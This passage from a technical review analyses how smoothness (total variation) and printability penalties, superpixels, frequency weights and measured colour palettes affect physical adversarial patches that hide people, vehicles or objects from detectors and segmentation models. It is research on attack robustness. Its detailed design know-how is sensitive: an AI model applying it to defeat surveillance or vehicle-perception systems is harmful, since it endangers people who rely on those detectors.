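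so on a large grid, doubling the block size roughly halves TV. The same thing happens in training. Suppose TV has weight γ and the patch contains a bright square of side $b$ on a dark background. The square's border is $4b$ pixel edges long, so dimming it by a small amount ε saves $4b\gamma\varepsilon$ in penalty. If dimming raises the attack loss by $g$ per pixel, the total rise is $b^2g\varepsilon$. The square keeps its contrast only if

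$$g > \frac{4\gamma}{b}.$$

To outweigh the smoothness penalty, a single pixel must help the attack ten times as much as each pixel in a 10 by 10 square. As γ grows, larger and larger shapes fail to outweigh the penalty, until the patch is nearly one flat colour.

TV is only a rough measure of how well a pattern survives being seen from a distance, though. The optimiser can lower TV by making shapes larger or by making fine detail fainter, but only larger shapes help at a distance. For example, a one-pixel checkerboard in two close shades of grey, 1/3 and 2/3, has 24 differences of 1/3. Its TV is therefore 8, the same as that of the full-contrast blocks, but it still averages to flat grey.

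The blocks also survived partly because they lined up with the camera's grid. If the camera's squares are shifted by one pixel, each covers two black and two white pixels, so the larger block pattern turns grey too. To survive reliably, shapes need to be clearly larger than the smallest area the camera can resolve.

### Why designers add it

*Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) gives the usual justification for the smoothness penalty, which is that smoother patterns are easier to realise physically. Papers differ on what problems rough patterns cause.

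*Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (Wang and Wang, 2023) attributes the need for smoothness to the printer's limited range of colours, which lowers contrast and can erase local detail. *DAP* gives a different reason, that sampling noise may keep a camera from capturing extreme differences between neighbouring pixels. *Ti-Patch* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2024) adds that smoother patches survive compression better.

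The attack in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* originally limited the overall size of the colour changes, and the resulting patterns looked pixelated and failed more often as the camera moved away. Replacing that limit with a TV penalty gave smoother patterns that worked from farther away. The paper reports this as an observation from early experiments, and it compares TV with another penalty rather than with no penalty.

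Smoothness can also make a patch look less strange to people. *TRAP* (2026), which attacks robot-control models that reason step by step before acting, raised the TV weight from 0.5 to 100 and reduced the share of fine detail in the patch by 98.7%. It reports disrupting at least one reasoning step in 13 of 15 trials, but this one figure can't show how success changed with the weight.

If the printer is the problem, a patch on a screen might not need the TV penalty. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), which shows patches on a phone to fool face recognition, drops the penalty for this reason and argues that this gives the patch more expressive power. However, the camera and the distance still blur a pattern shown on a screen.

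None of these reasons predicts that TV will make a patch stronger in digital tests. Let $P_0$ be the patch that minimises the attack loss $L$ alone, and $P_\gamma$ the patch that minimises $L + \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}$. By definition,

$$L(P_0)\le L(P_\gamma),$$

so if the optimiser does its job, adding TV can only leave the attack loss unchanged or make it worse. Digital tests do shrink patches, but training usually shrinks them in the same way, so the attack loss already accounts for that.

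Wu and colleagues give a reason to expect the smoothness penalty to help in digital tests. Their patch is 250 by 150 pixels, and the rendering function almost always shrinks it to fit a person. Bilinear resizing computes each new pixel from the four nearest old ones, so shrinking a patch tenfold in each direction uses at most 4 of every 100 patch pixels. The unused pixels have zero columns in the rendering matrix $M_t$ and get no gradient from the attack loss. Random shifts and rotations change which pixels the renderer uses, but some are still rarely used and stay close to their random starting colours.

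The total variation (TV) penalty provides a gradient for pixels that get little or no gradient from the attack loss, pulling their values towards those of neighbours that the attack loss has already shaped. Wu and colleagues kept the penalty's weight just large enough to prevent outlier pixels without visibly distorting the patch.

Neglected pixels can weaken a patch in digital tests when the objects have new sizes and the renderer reads pixels it skipped in training. They may do more harm in front of a camera, because it averages over the whole surface, including pixels a renderer would skip, and mixes their leftover noise into the rest of the patch. TV could therefore improve physical results by repairing this side effect of digital training, even if the printer reproduced every detail perfectly.

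### What happens when the penalty is removed

Woo and Lee tested seven TV weights on one of their designs for hiding cars in overhead photographs, a patch made of strips around the car. They trained it with simulated weather and tested it digitally on one YOLOv3 detector. The table gives the average objectness reduction in per cent at each weight.

| Test images | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 20 | 40 |
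|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 33.18 | 80.79 | 79.37 | 76.23 | 72.54 | 53.52 | 47.19 |
| With weather | 36.76 | 71.32 | 71.80 | 69.17 | 66.72 | 56.26 | 53.23 |

A random patch lowered objectness on normal images by 20.65%. Without the total variation (TV) penalty, the adversarial patch in the same place did only about 12.5 percentage points better. Giving the penalty a weight of 1.0 more than doubled the adversarial patch's effect. Larger weights then slowly weakened it, as they penalized fine detail more heavily.

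The most informative result is at a weight of 40, where the patch was almost one uniform colour yet still beat the patch trained without TV. An optimiser with no penalty could also have produced that near-uniform patch. If training and testing conditions matched, a well-optimised patch without TV should therefore have been at least as strong, so the training without TV evidently went wrong.

Wu and colleagues' explanation fits the weak result better than Woo and Lee's. Each strip is 400 pixels long, but the whole image that reaches the detector is only 256 pixels wide, so much of the strip's detail is lost before detection. Woo and Lee say that a patch without TV lacks the regularity it needs for stable physical use, but that can't be the reason here because nobody printed these patches.

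The sweep has no weights between 0 and 1.0, so it can't show how small a TV weight would have been enough. The results at 1.0 and 2.5 also differ too little to mean much without repeated training runs. And the sweep reports only objectness reduction, which ranked patches with and without weather training in the opposite order from mAP.

Zhu and colleagues also found that TV strengthened their attack digitally on the two detectors they trained against. They trained 300 by 300 patches on 416 by 416 images, so most patches shrank a good deal. Removing TV raised mAP from 23.61% to 25.04% on YOLOv5 and from 29.27% to 37.81% on Faster R-CNN. On Faster R-CNN, this weakened the attack more than removing any other part of their method. On SSD, which they hadn't trained against, mAP barely changed (32.08% with TV and 31.87% without). They say that patches without TV are noisy and less robust in the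 physical world, but this experiment was digital too. Neglected pixels could explain the results on the first two detectors, though it's unclear why SSD would be unaffected.

The digital gain seems to disappear when every patch pixel is used in training. Leonenkova and colleagues attacked software that rates video quality on a scale of 100, with patches that raise its ratings. They pasted in their 100 by 100 pixel patches without shrinking them and rotated them only by multiples of 90°, so the renderer never skipped a pixel. Adding TV and the printability penalty (NPS) together reduced the average rise from 16.07 to 15.50 points on new photographs and from 16.49 to 14.56 on videos.

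The patches ranked differently on camera than in digital tests. The strongest of the eight printed patches was trained with TV, NPS and random brightness changes but without rotation. In digital tests it had been slightly weaker than an otherwise similar patch without those three additions (28.85 points compared with 30.19). This is the pattern we would expect from the physical arguments for TV, with a patch that is slightly weaker in digital tests but stronger on camera. But the patch had all three additions, so TV may not be the cause of the improvement, and the camera was never more than 28 centimetres away.

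Yuan and Zhang's 3D scenes give less reason to expect a gain, since TV and NPS there mainly affected smoothness and printability.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* seems to contradict the sweep by Woo and Lee. It trained a large set of patches against YOLOv2, with a TV weight of either 0 or 2.5, and found a negligible difference in digital attack strength. But all of these patches consisted of uniformly coloured superpixels. If the renderer samples any pixel in a superpixel, the whole superpixel gets the gradient, so hardly any pixels go without one. The superpixels also remove isolated specks before TV can act on them.

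The two results are compatible, because TV may matter a lot for an ordinary patch and very little for one that already has coarse structure. The studies also used different detectors, objects and patch shapes, any of which could contribute to the difference. The superpixel study's comparison doesn't include a patch trained in the same pipeline without superpixels or TV, which would help settle the question.

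### Superpixels

TV makes fine detail expensive, whereas superpixels rule out most of it. The method that the superpixel study uses, Simple Linear Iterative Clustering (SLIC), describes each pixel by five numbers: two for its position and three for its colour. The distance between a pixel and the centre of a cluster is

$$D=\sqrt{\omega D_s^2+D_c^2},$$

where $D_s$ is the distance in position, $D_c$ the distance in colour, and ω sets how much position counts. SLIC assigns every pixel to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its pixels, and repeats. The program then paints every cluster in its mean colour.

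Earlier attacks ran SLIC once, before training, and kept the regions fixed. Here the program reclusters the patch during training, so the regions can change shape. Assigning a pixel to a cluster is an all-or-nothing choice with no useful gradient, so the researchers treat the assignments as fixed while they compute each gradient. The result is simple. If $S$ is the cluster that contains pixel $i$, and $g_k$ is the gradient of the loss at painted pixel $k$, then pixel $i$ receives

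$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S} g_k.$$

Every pixel in a cluster gets the cluster's average gradient. For example, four pixels with gradients of 1, 1, −1 and 0 would each get 0.25 and change together.

The study describes superpixels as an improvement on TV, which it says produces only smooth gradations of colour. That is truer of squared differences than of the root form the study uses, which penalises a straight sharp edge as much as a gradual one. The clearer advantage of superpixels is that they set the size of the shapes regardless of contrast, so the optimiser can't add fine detail, even if it is faint.

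The attack was ineffective with fewer than 1,000 superpixels. It improved sharply at around 1,000, and larger numbers brought no further gain. On a 300 by 300 pixel patch, 1,000 superpixels would average 90 pixels each, the area of a square about 9.5 pixels wide.

In the transfer tests, the patch with 4,000 superpixels left YOLOv2's AP at 22.23% and the one with 3,600 left it at 16.28%, compared with 24.97% for the Thys patch. The two superpixel patches differ only in their number of superpixels, which the study found has no effect in this range. The 6-point difference between them is therefore probably chance variation, and it is more than twice the 2.74-point difference between the weaker superpixel patch and the Thys patch.

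Another comparison favours superpixels more clearly. The researchers trained their superpixel patches without NPS. A patch made with Thys and colleagues' method, also without NPS, lowered AP only to 44.60%.

Clustering a finished patch didn't help and left AP at 30.64%, presumably because it averaged away fine detail that the optimiser had placed where the attack depended on it. When clustering is part of training, the optimiser can search for patterns that work despite it.

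In the distance test, a screen attached to life-sized cardboard figures displayed the patches while the camera moved from 2 to 9 metres away. The superpixel patches gave lower detection scores than the Thys patch at most distances, but the scores varied a lot. The detector's confidence also fell for figures with no patch as the camera moved away, so a low score at 9 metres is partly due to distance.

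Both chosen patches were near the fine end of the range, which is a bit surprising if the aim is to work at a distance. A patch with about 1,000 superpixels was just as effective in digital tests and has larger regions, so it might well have worked from farther away.

### Coarse grids and low frequencies

A simpler way to build in coarseness is to optimise a small image and enlarge it. A 20 by 20 grid has 1,200 colour values, compared with 270,000 for a 300 by 300 patch. Each value controls a 15 by 15 block, and its gradient is the sum of the gradients of the pixels in that block. Superpixels work similarly but adapt the shapes of the regions to the attack. A fixed grid is easier to implement, but it may waste some of its few colours on badly placed blocks.

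Lei and colleagues limit fine detail by reweighting the patch's frequencies instead. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, with broad shapes in the low frequencies and fine detail in the high ones. Their method converts the patch to a colour format that separates brightness from colour, applies the transform, multiplies each frequency by a weight and converts the result back into an image. Training adjusts the weights together with the patch. Shrinking the patch removes high frequencies, so the attack loss should favour low ones even though nothing in the method forces the high ones down.

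The patch was 950 by 950 pixels, larger than the 612 by 612 image, so the renderer always shrank it. Lei and colleagues compared it with a patch made by the method of Thys and colleagues on YOLOv3, and separated people into large (more than 60% of the image height) and small (less than 30%). The table gives success rates in per cent.

| People | No patch | Random patch | Without frequency weights | With frequency weights |
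|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.83 | 21.76 | 91.12 | 93.68 |
| Large | 19.26 | 23.62 | 96.98 | 96.75 |
| Medium | 13.61 | 16.60 | 92.52 | 96.41 |
| Small | 20.69 | 25.01 | 83.03 | 87.21 |

The gain is about 4 percentage points for small and medium people, whose patches shrink most, and there is none for large people. This is what we would expect if coarse structure helps against loss of detail. The same pattern held on two other detectors, RetinaNet and YOLOv4. Without the colour conversion, however, the frequency weights lowered overall success to 85.33%, well below that of the patch with no weights.

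Two further results are hard to trust. Lei and colleagues used the frequency weights only for the first seven passes through the training data. They report that using the weights throughout reduced success to 88.02%, because it suppressed too much detail, and that saving the finished patch as a JPEG reduced success to 88.03%. The two experiments' figures for large, medium and small people also differ by at most 0.01. Two different experiments are unlikely to agree so closely, so one set of figures is probably a copying error.

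### Patches that look natural

Natural images have smooth areas and gradual changes of colour, so a patch that resembles one has some of the same structure. Patches are usually made to look natural mainly to avoid attracting attention, and any robustness to viewing distance is a by-product.

Wang and Wang start from a real picture and let each pixel change only slightly. With changes of up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a relative patch size of 0.3, they fooled four image classifiers on more than 90% of digital images. They made each patch for a single image. They also printed patches for three household objects and fooled a classifier with all three.

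Their published algorithm adds the TV term to the attack objective and then moves the patch in the direction that increases the total, which would reward roughness instead of smoothness. Either this is a misprint or the penalty worked against its stated purpose. In either case, most of the smoothness in these patches probably comes from the original picture.

Other methods use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The attacker can freeze a trained generator and optimise its input, a short list of random numbers, so that the output looks like, for example, a flower and also fools the detector. In *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022) compared several such methods with a conventional patch on YOLOv3. They placed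 each patch at one fixed position in the image, so it had to hide people nearby as well as any people it covered.

| Patch | AP for people (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80.3 |
| Black square | 55.2 |
| GAN patches (six) | 32.0 to 46.0 |
| Conventional patch | 28.4 |

The conventional patch lowered AP by 26.8 percentage points more than the black square did, and the GAN patches lowered it by 9.2 to 23.2 points more. Making the patches look natural therefore made them less effective, but how much less is uncertain, because the test set had only 45 images and two patches made with the same method left AP at 39.3% and 32.0%.

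The generator didn't guarantee a natural appearance either. With longer training, some patches turned almost completely black, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues had to randomly vary the brightness and contrast to keep the flowers visible. They also kept these patches at the generator's output size, 64 by 64 or 128 by 128 pixels, because resizing would lose information. The comparison therefore leaves out the loss of detail that a distant camera would cause.

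## What does the printability penalty do, and is it needed?

A smooth patch can still contain colours that no printer can produce. The non-printability score (NPS) penalises such colours by comparing each pixel with a list of printable ones.

### Colours that ink cannot reach

Lim explains in *Our Printer Photo Tests* that displays can show a much wider range of colours than printers can because they make colours differently. A screen adds red, green and blue light, so it can show an intense red by switching off the green and blue. A printer lays cyan, magenta, yellow and black inks on white paper, and the inks absorb part of the light. It makes red from magenta and yellow, but real inks also absorb some of the light they should reflect, so the red comes out duller.

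A device's gamut is the range of colours it can produce. When a file contains a colour outside the gamut, the printing software replaces it with one on the gamut's boundary. The gamut depends on the paper as well as the printer, so a list of printable colours made for one combination may not fit another.

Sharif and colleagues measured the set of colours their printer could reproduce by printing a palette that covered a fifth of the RGB colour space at even spacing and photographing it. The photograph contained at least 10,000 distinct colours, which they reduced to 30 representative ones to save computation.

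Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours and scanned it. The median colour error was 14.4, on a scale where people can just notice a difference of about 1, and one colour in twenty was off by more than 24.9. On average, the printed colours were 46% less vivid than the requested ones.

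### Two formulas with one name

Let $C$ be the list of printable colours and $p$ a pixel of the patch $P$. Sharif and colleagues multiply the pixel's distances to all the printable colours, while Thys and colleagues take only the distance to the nearest one:

$$\mathrm{NPS}_{\text{prod}}(P)=\sum_{p\in P}\;\prod_{c\in C}|p-c|,\qquad \mathrm{NPS}_{\text{min}}(P)=\sum_{p\in P}\;\min_{c\in C}|p-c|.$$

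Both are zero when every pixel has a colour on the list. Suppose the list holds only black, white and a dull red, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and distance is the sum of the differences in red, green and blue.

| Patch colour | To black | To white | To dull red | Nearest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure red (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
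| Dull red (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nearest-colour formula pulls pure red only towards the dull red. The product formula pulls it towards every listed colour, with a strength equal to the product of pure red's distances to the other colours, which is 2.0 for the dull red, 0.8 for black and 0.4 for white. The nearest colour therefore usually dominates, but the others interfere.

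Adding a printable colour to the list can also raise the product for another colour that is no harder to print than before. If the printer can also print a green, (0.1, 0.6, 0.1), the nearest-colour penalty for pure red stays at 0.4, but the green is 1.6 away from red, so the product rises from 0.8 to 1.28. With 30 colours such effects become extreme, because thirty distances of 0.5 multiply to about a billionth and thirty distances of 1.2 to about 237. The product therefore has a strong effect on colours far from most of the list and may have almost none on the rest, whether or not they are printable.

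Both formulas measure a colour's distance from a list of printable colours rather than from the printer's full gamut, so they penalise printable colours that fall between the listed ones. For example, both rate mid-grey as less printable than pure red, although any printer with black ink and white paper can make grey by spacing out black dots. A list of 30 colours has smaller gaps than a list of three, but the formulas still penalise many shades that would print well.

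Later work doesn't always distinguish the two formulas. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* gives a third, the squared distance to the nearest colour, and credits it to Sharif and colleagues. Leonenkova and colleagues use the product. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, average over pixels instead of summing, so a weight chosen for one version is of little use in another.

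### What the penalty leaves out

The list contains colours that the printer has produced, but the printer may not reproduce those colours faithfully when given them as input. In the example, the dull red may be on the list because the printer produced it when sent pure red. If the optimiser settles on the dull red and the designer sends that value to the printer, the print may come out duller still.

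Sharif and colleagues dealt with this in a separate step. They built a map $m$ from requested colours to printed ones, and for each patch colour $p$ they requested the colour $\tilde p$ that minimised $|p-m(\tilde p)|$. To get the dull red, they would request pure red. Thys and colleagues use the penalty but describe no such correction.

Even a corrected colour is accurate only for the light and camera used to photograph the palette. NPS does not account for yellowish lighting, glare on glossy paper or a camera's automatic colour balance. Sharif and colleagues could largely ignore these effects because they took their test photographs at a fixed distance in a room without exterior windows.

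### Do patches need it?

Brown and colleagues printed their toaster sticker without optimising it for printability, and it worked, so NPS isn't strictly necessary. They suggest its absence may explain why the sticker did less well on a phone app than their digital tests on unseen classifiers would predict. But the app used a different model as well as a real camera, so the weaker result could have several causes.

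The largest reported difference comes from *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, the superpixel study. Its researchers dropped NPS because they showed their patches on a screen. This removes the problem of ink but doesn't fully justify dropping NPS, since screens can't reproduce every colour either. Their Thys-style control patch, trained without NPS, left AP at 44.60%, compared with 24.97% for the original, which Thys and colleagues trained with NPS.

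The patch trained with NPS was much stronger in a test that involved no printing, but a difference in the training set-up, or chance, seems a more likely explanation than NPS itself. NPS pulls each pixel towards a listed colour regardless of its neighbours, so, unlike TV, it can't remove the specks left by neglected pixels.

Single training runs aren't enough to answer the question. If the 6-point gap between the study's two superpixel patches is typical of chance variation, a gap of nearly 20 points is probably not due to chance alone, but one pair of patches gives only a rough estimate of that variation. The original patch may also have been the best of several attempts, while the control was a single new one. Even a gap that held up over many runs wouldn't be evidence about printed colours.

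Experiments with printed patches don't isolate NPS either:

- *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) printed patches meant to make a detector report a stop sign. The detector's confidence stayed below the threshold of 0.5, and the paper blames NPS for restricting the colours. Only a printed patch trained without NPS could show whether the penalty or the printing was at fault.
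- Na and colleagues trained with NPS and got working prints. Their patches hid snacks in 69% of video frames and fruit in 78%, while random-noise patches disrupted at most 4 frames in 150. The penalty evidently doesn't prevent success, but these patches might have worked without it.
- Tan and colleagues printed a patch on a T-shirt, compared its hues before and after printing, and credit NPS with greatly reducing the colour loss. A before-and-after comparison of one patch can't show how much its colours would have changed without the penalty.
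- *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021) added NPS only for its printed experiment, so its digital and printed results differ in both the training and the medium.

Leonenkova and colleagues did print patches with and without NPS, but they always switched it on together with TV. A convincing test would train several patches with NPS and several without, keep everything else the same, and print them all on the same printer, but none of these experiments does that.

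### Training with a measured gamut

Shrestha and colleagues ran the closest test, though their constraint was stricter than NPS. They restricted every patch colour to a fixed palette and compared two palettes, one spaced evenly through RGB space and one taken from their printed chart. They trained three patches with each palette, and all seventeen recorded training settings were otherwise the same.

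The patches were decals for vehicle roofs, seen from above in a simulated city. Most of the attacked models were segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. The table gives the percentage of vehicles a model detected in the clean image but missed under attack. The control is an unoptimised decal of the same size.

| Model | Control | Even palette | Measured palette |
|---|---|---|---|
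| DeepLabv3-R101 (segmentation) | 17.3 | 65.5 | 77.5 |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation, used in training) | 0.1 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| SegFormer-B2 (segmentation) | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CLIPSeg (segmentation from the prompt "a car") | 32.6 | 55.3 | 43.4 |
| FCOS (detector) | 4.9 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.4 |

In each of these rows, all three patches with one palette beat all three with the other. The same was true of CLIPSeg with a second prompt, where the even palette again did better. On the other five models, the results overlapped or were too close to distinguish. With three patches per palette, complete separation happens by chance one time in ten, so about one would be expected by chance in twelve comparisons. There were seven, although the comparisons aren't independent because they all use the same six patches.

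Printable colours therefore helped the attack against some models and hurt it against others. This doesn't contradict the rule that a constraint can't improve the best achievable training loss, because neither palette contains the other. The simulation also favoured the even palette, since it displayed colours that the printer would have dulled.

Shrestha and colleagues used eleven more patches, all on SegFormer-B0, to test whether the gains arise because muted colours or a smaller palette steer the optimiser towards patterns that survive at a distance. Making the eight measured colours up to 1.8 times as vivid hardly changed the success rate (14.2% to 15.1%), but halving their vividness lowered it to 10.3%. Palettes of 3 to 32 colours showed no trend.

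The choice of hues did matter. Three palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and vividness, but random hues, scored 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. Each palette had only one training run, and earlier runs with identical settings had ranged from 12.7% to 17.2%, so only the 3.5% score clearly stands out. The reason that palette did so badly is unknown.

Shrestha and colleagues printed only the decal with measured colours. It failed in all 21 attempts on toy vehicles photographed at the equivalent of the simulated altitudes. Without a printed decal from the other palette to compare it with, we can't tell whether measuring the gamut helps in print.

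### Other ways to handle colour

A fixed palette guarantees printable colours, whereas a penalty only encourages them. But choosing a colour from a list, like assigning a pixel to a superpixel, gives no useful gradient. When computing gradients, Shrestha and colleagues first ignored the step that replaces each colour with the nearest one in the palette. Against one model, UPerNet-Swin-T, the resulting patch succeeded only 0.5% of the time, barely more than the control's 0.3%. This could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model was robust, but success rose to 5.9% when they gave each region of the patch an adjustable score for each ink and also changed the attack loss.

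A softer option is to replace the hard minimum in NPS with a smooth one,

$$-\beta\log\sum_{c\in C} e^{-d(p,c)/\beta},$$

which lets several colours pull at once. Shrestha and colleagues use β = 0.25 and a perceptual distance $d$. At that setting, a colour one unit farther away than the nearest has only about 2% of its pull, so the smoothing matters mainly when two colours are almost equally close.

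Leonenkova and colleagues tried the most restricted palette, black and white, because printers distort those two colours least. In digital tests, it cut the rise in the attacked software's quality ratings from 28.85 to 18.93 points for one design and from 16.39 to 9.88 for another. They had hoped it would do better in print, but it didn't. The software seems to depend heavily on colour, so a person detector might react differently.

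The colour map that Sharif and colleagues used after training could also be applied during training, as part of the rendering function. Pure red would then be rendered as the dull red that the printer produces, so choosing a red beyond the printer's range would not lower the loss. This would make NPS largely redundant, as long as the map interpolates smoothly enough to give gradients. But the map treats each pixel separately, so it can't represent ink spreading into neighbouring areas.

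Learned print-and-capture models, sometimes called digital-to-physical (D2P) models, can represent such effects. They replace the map with a neural network trained on pairs of digital images and photographs of their printed versions, and gradients pass through this network to the patch. Wei and colleagues trained a similar network to imitate camera software, but it leaves out the printer. A D2P model needs new data for each combination of printer, paper and camera, and optimisation may favour colours or patterns for which the model's predictions are wrong.

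The easiest alternative is to vary colours randomly within EOT, as Athalye and colleagues did for their printed turtle. Wang and colleagues list typical ranges of 0.5 to 1.5 for contrast and ±0.25 for brightness. If the program multiplies each colour value by the contrast and then adds the brightness, a contrast of 0.7 and a brightness of 0.1 turn pure red into exactly the dull red of the example. But the same draw turns white into light grey and black into dark grey, although the printer in the example prints both correctly. Random variation can include each colour's error in some draw without any draw reproducing all the printer's errors at once. It also weakens the patch somewhat by making it withstand errors that never occur, because a given printer distorts a given colour in much the same way each time.

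Wang and Wang use gamma correction, which raises every colour value to a power, and train the patch to work even with the least favourable nearby power. This covers prints whose middle tones come out too light or too dark. But gamma correction leaves pure red unchanged, because its channel values are all 0 or 1, which stay the same when raised to any positive power. Printers dull fully saturated colours like this one most.

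## How are the terms weighed against one another?

With γ as the weight on TV and δ as the weight on NPS, the combined objective is

$$J(P)=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L(R_t(x,P))\big]+\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P)+\delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(P).$$

Changes of view and differences between scenes enter through the average, so the designer sets their importance by choosing which images and transformations to sample rather than by assigning weights. Total variation (TV) and the non-printability score (NPS) need weights because their units differ from those of the attack loss.

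Each weight sets how much the attack loss can rise in exchange for a one-unit drop in the weighted term. A change that lowers TV by one unit therefore reduces $J$ as long as the attack loss rises by less than γ. If the attack loss is the highest objectness score in the image, TV is an average per pixel and γ = 2.5, lowering TV by 0.1 offsets a rise in objectness of up to 0.25. Only the relative weights of the terms matter, because doubling the attack loss and both weights doubles $J$ for every patch and leaves the best patch the same.

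A designer who doesn't need a property can set its weight to zero. The objective in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) contains only the attack loss, averaged over images and transformations. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) keeps TV but drops NPS, because it shows its patches on a screen.

### Sums and means

The effect of a weight depends heavily on whether a penalty is summed or averaged over the pixels in a patch, and papers often print TV and NPS as sums. Du and colleagues print both as sums, with weights of 2.5 for TV and 0.01 for NPS. The table shows what each term would contribute to the total if both penalties averaged 0.1 per pixel on a 300 by 300 patch.

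| Term | Weight | Contribution as a mean | Contribution as a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest objectness score | 1 | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| TV | 2.5 | 0.25 | 22,500 |
| NPS | 0.01 | 0.001 | 90 |

If the program used sums, the attack loss would have almost no influence on the patch. A flat patch in a printable colour has no penalty, and its attack loss is at most 1. The best patch can't have a higher total, so its summed TV can't exceed 1/2.5 = 0.4. One white pixel next to a black one exceeds this limit, so the best patch would look blank.

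The published patches don't look blank, and Woo and Lee's patch became nearly uniform only when they raised the TV weight to 40. If the code averages TV over the pixels, then by the same argument the average can be at most 0.4 at a weight of 2.5, which allows a busy pattern, and 0.025 at a weight of 40, which allows very little variation. These studies' code therefore almost certainly divides TV by something close to the number of pixels, even where the printed formula doesn't.

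The case is less clear for NPS, because a patch made entirely of listed colours can have a visible pattern and still have a summed NPS of zero. If the weight of 0.01 applies to a mean, like the one Na and colleagues print, NPS adds almost nothing to the loss. Colours with values from 0 to 1 are at most √3 (about 1.7) apart, so the weighted term can't exceed 0.017. It could still change pixels that get no gradient from the other terms, because Adam, the optimiser these studies use, divides each pixel's step by the recent size of its gradients.

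This is another reason to doubt that NPS caused the nearly 20-point gap between the two Thys-style patches in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, if the original patch used the same weight on a mean.

Averaging TV over the pixels doesn't make its weight fully transferable between resolutions either. Doubling a design's width and height in pixels doubles the length of its edges and quadruples the number of pixels, so the summed TV doubles and the mean halves. Dividing the sum by the patch's width in pixels would keep the value roughly constant.

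Other conventions change the scale too:

- Zhu and colleagues clip pixel values at 255. TV on a scale of 0 to 255 is 255 times as large as on a scale of 0 to 1.
- With the eight-neighbour TV that Lei and colleagues use, a straight edge costs six times as much as in the usual formula if the program adds absolute differences.
- *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation* (2025) squares the distance in NPS, so a colour 0.1 away from the nearest printable one costs 0.01 instead of 0.1.

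### How 0.01 and 2.5 spread

Thys and colleagues used the three-term sum against person detectors in 2019. They say they chose the weights empirically, but their paper doesn't give the values, though it links to its code. Du and colleagues adapted the method in 2021, with weights of 0.01 for NPS and 2.5 for TV. The 2025 superpixel study also uses 2.5 for TV, citing Thys and colleagues for the value. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues used 2.5 for TV without NPS, and Woo and Lee used both weights, citing prior work.

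Woo and Lee also chose their default TV weight of 2.5 partly for appearance. In preliminary runs, patches with weights of 1.0 and 2.5 looked less unnatural than others and still attacked well, and they judged 2.5 the better compromise. They based this on how the patches looked on a screen, and no test with printed patches supports the choice.

The weights stayed the same while the detectors, hidden objects, patch sizes and attack losses changed. Zhu and colleagues, for example, multiply the average objectness by a cross-entropy term that has no upper limit, so a TV weight of 2.5 doesn't produce the same smoothness with their loss as with one that can't exceed 1.

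Zhu and colleagues also give TV a lower bound of 0.1, which they say keeps it from vanishing. But once TV falls below the bound, the penalty is constant and its gradient is zero, so it no longer pushes the patch to become smoother. If TV were a sum over 90,000 pixels, almost any visible pattern would exceed 0.1 and the bound would hardly ever matter, so the program probably averages here as well. If the program applies the bound after multiplying TV by 2.5, the penalty becomes constant when TV falls below 0.04 instead of 0.1.

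Published code can settle such details, but its settings may differ from the paper's. In a correction in *patch_config.py*, part of the code released with the Thys paper, Van Ranst (2019) says that reproducing the paper requires minimising the object score, not the class score. Anyone who used the earlier settings probably combined the original penalties with a different attack loss.

### The attack loss changes the rate

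The four candidate boxes from the earlier example have raw scores of 3, 2.5, 0 and −4. The squared hinge loss that Wu and colleagues use gives 16 + 12.25 + 1 + 0 = 29.25 for these boxes, while a loss that takes only the highest score, as a probability, gives 0.95. A TV weight that has a large effect alongside the highest-score loss may therefore have little effect alongside the squared hinge. The difference between the two losses also depends on the number of candidates, which varies with the detector and the input size.

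Long and colleagues minimise the mean score of the detected boxes. With ten boxes, lowering one from 0.9 to 0.4 reduces the mean by only 0.05, so the same TV weight restrains the patch more than it would with the maximum.

The relative weight of the terms can differ even between attacks in the same study. Na and colleagues hide an object using a loss that ranges from 0 to 1. To make the detector report a chosen wrong class, they use a loss that ranges from 0 to 3. It adds the highest score of any other class to twice the amount by which the chosen class's score falls short of 1. They doubled this shortfall because they found it hard to raise the chosen class's score from zero, but doubling it also weakened both penalties relative to the attack loss.

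Adding models or attack goals also changes the relative weight of the TV penalty. Wu and colleagues sum the losses of all the detectors in an ensemble, so a fixed TV penalty counts for less with three detectors than with one. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by normalising their detector weights. *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors mounted on infrastructure, adds a second attack loss for sequences of frames, so its TV weight has to balance both attack losses together.

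The balance also shifts during training, because a loss based on probabilities flattens out near 0 and 1. The penalties dominate near those extremes, and the attack term has the most influence in between. Weights would be easier to compare across papers if each paper also reported the value of every term for the finished patch, along with the formula used.

### Where the aims overlap

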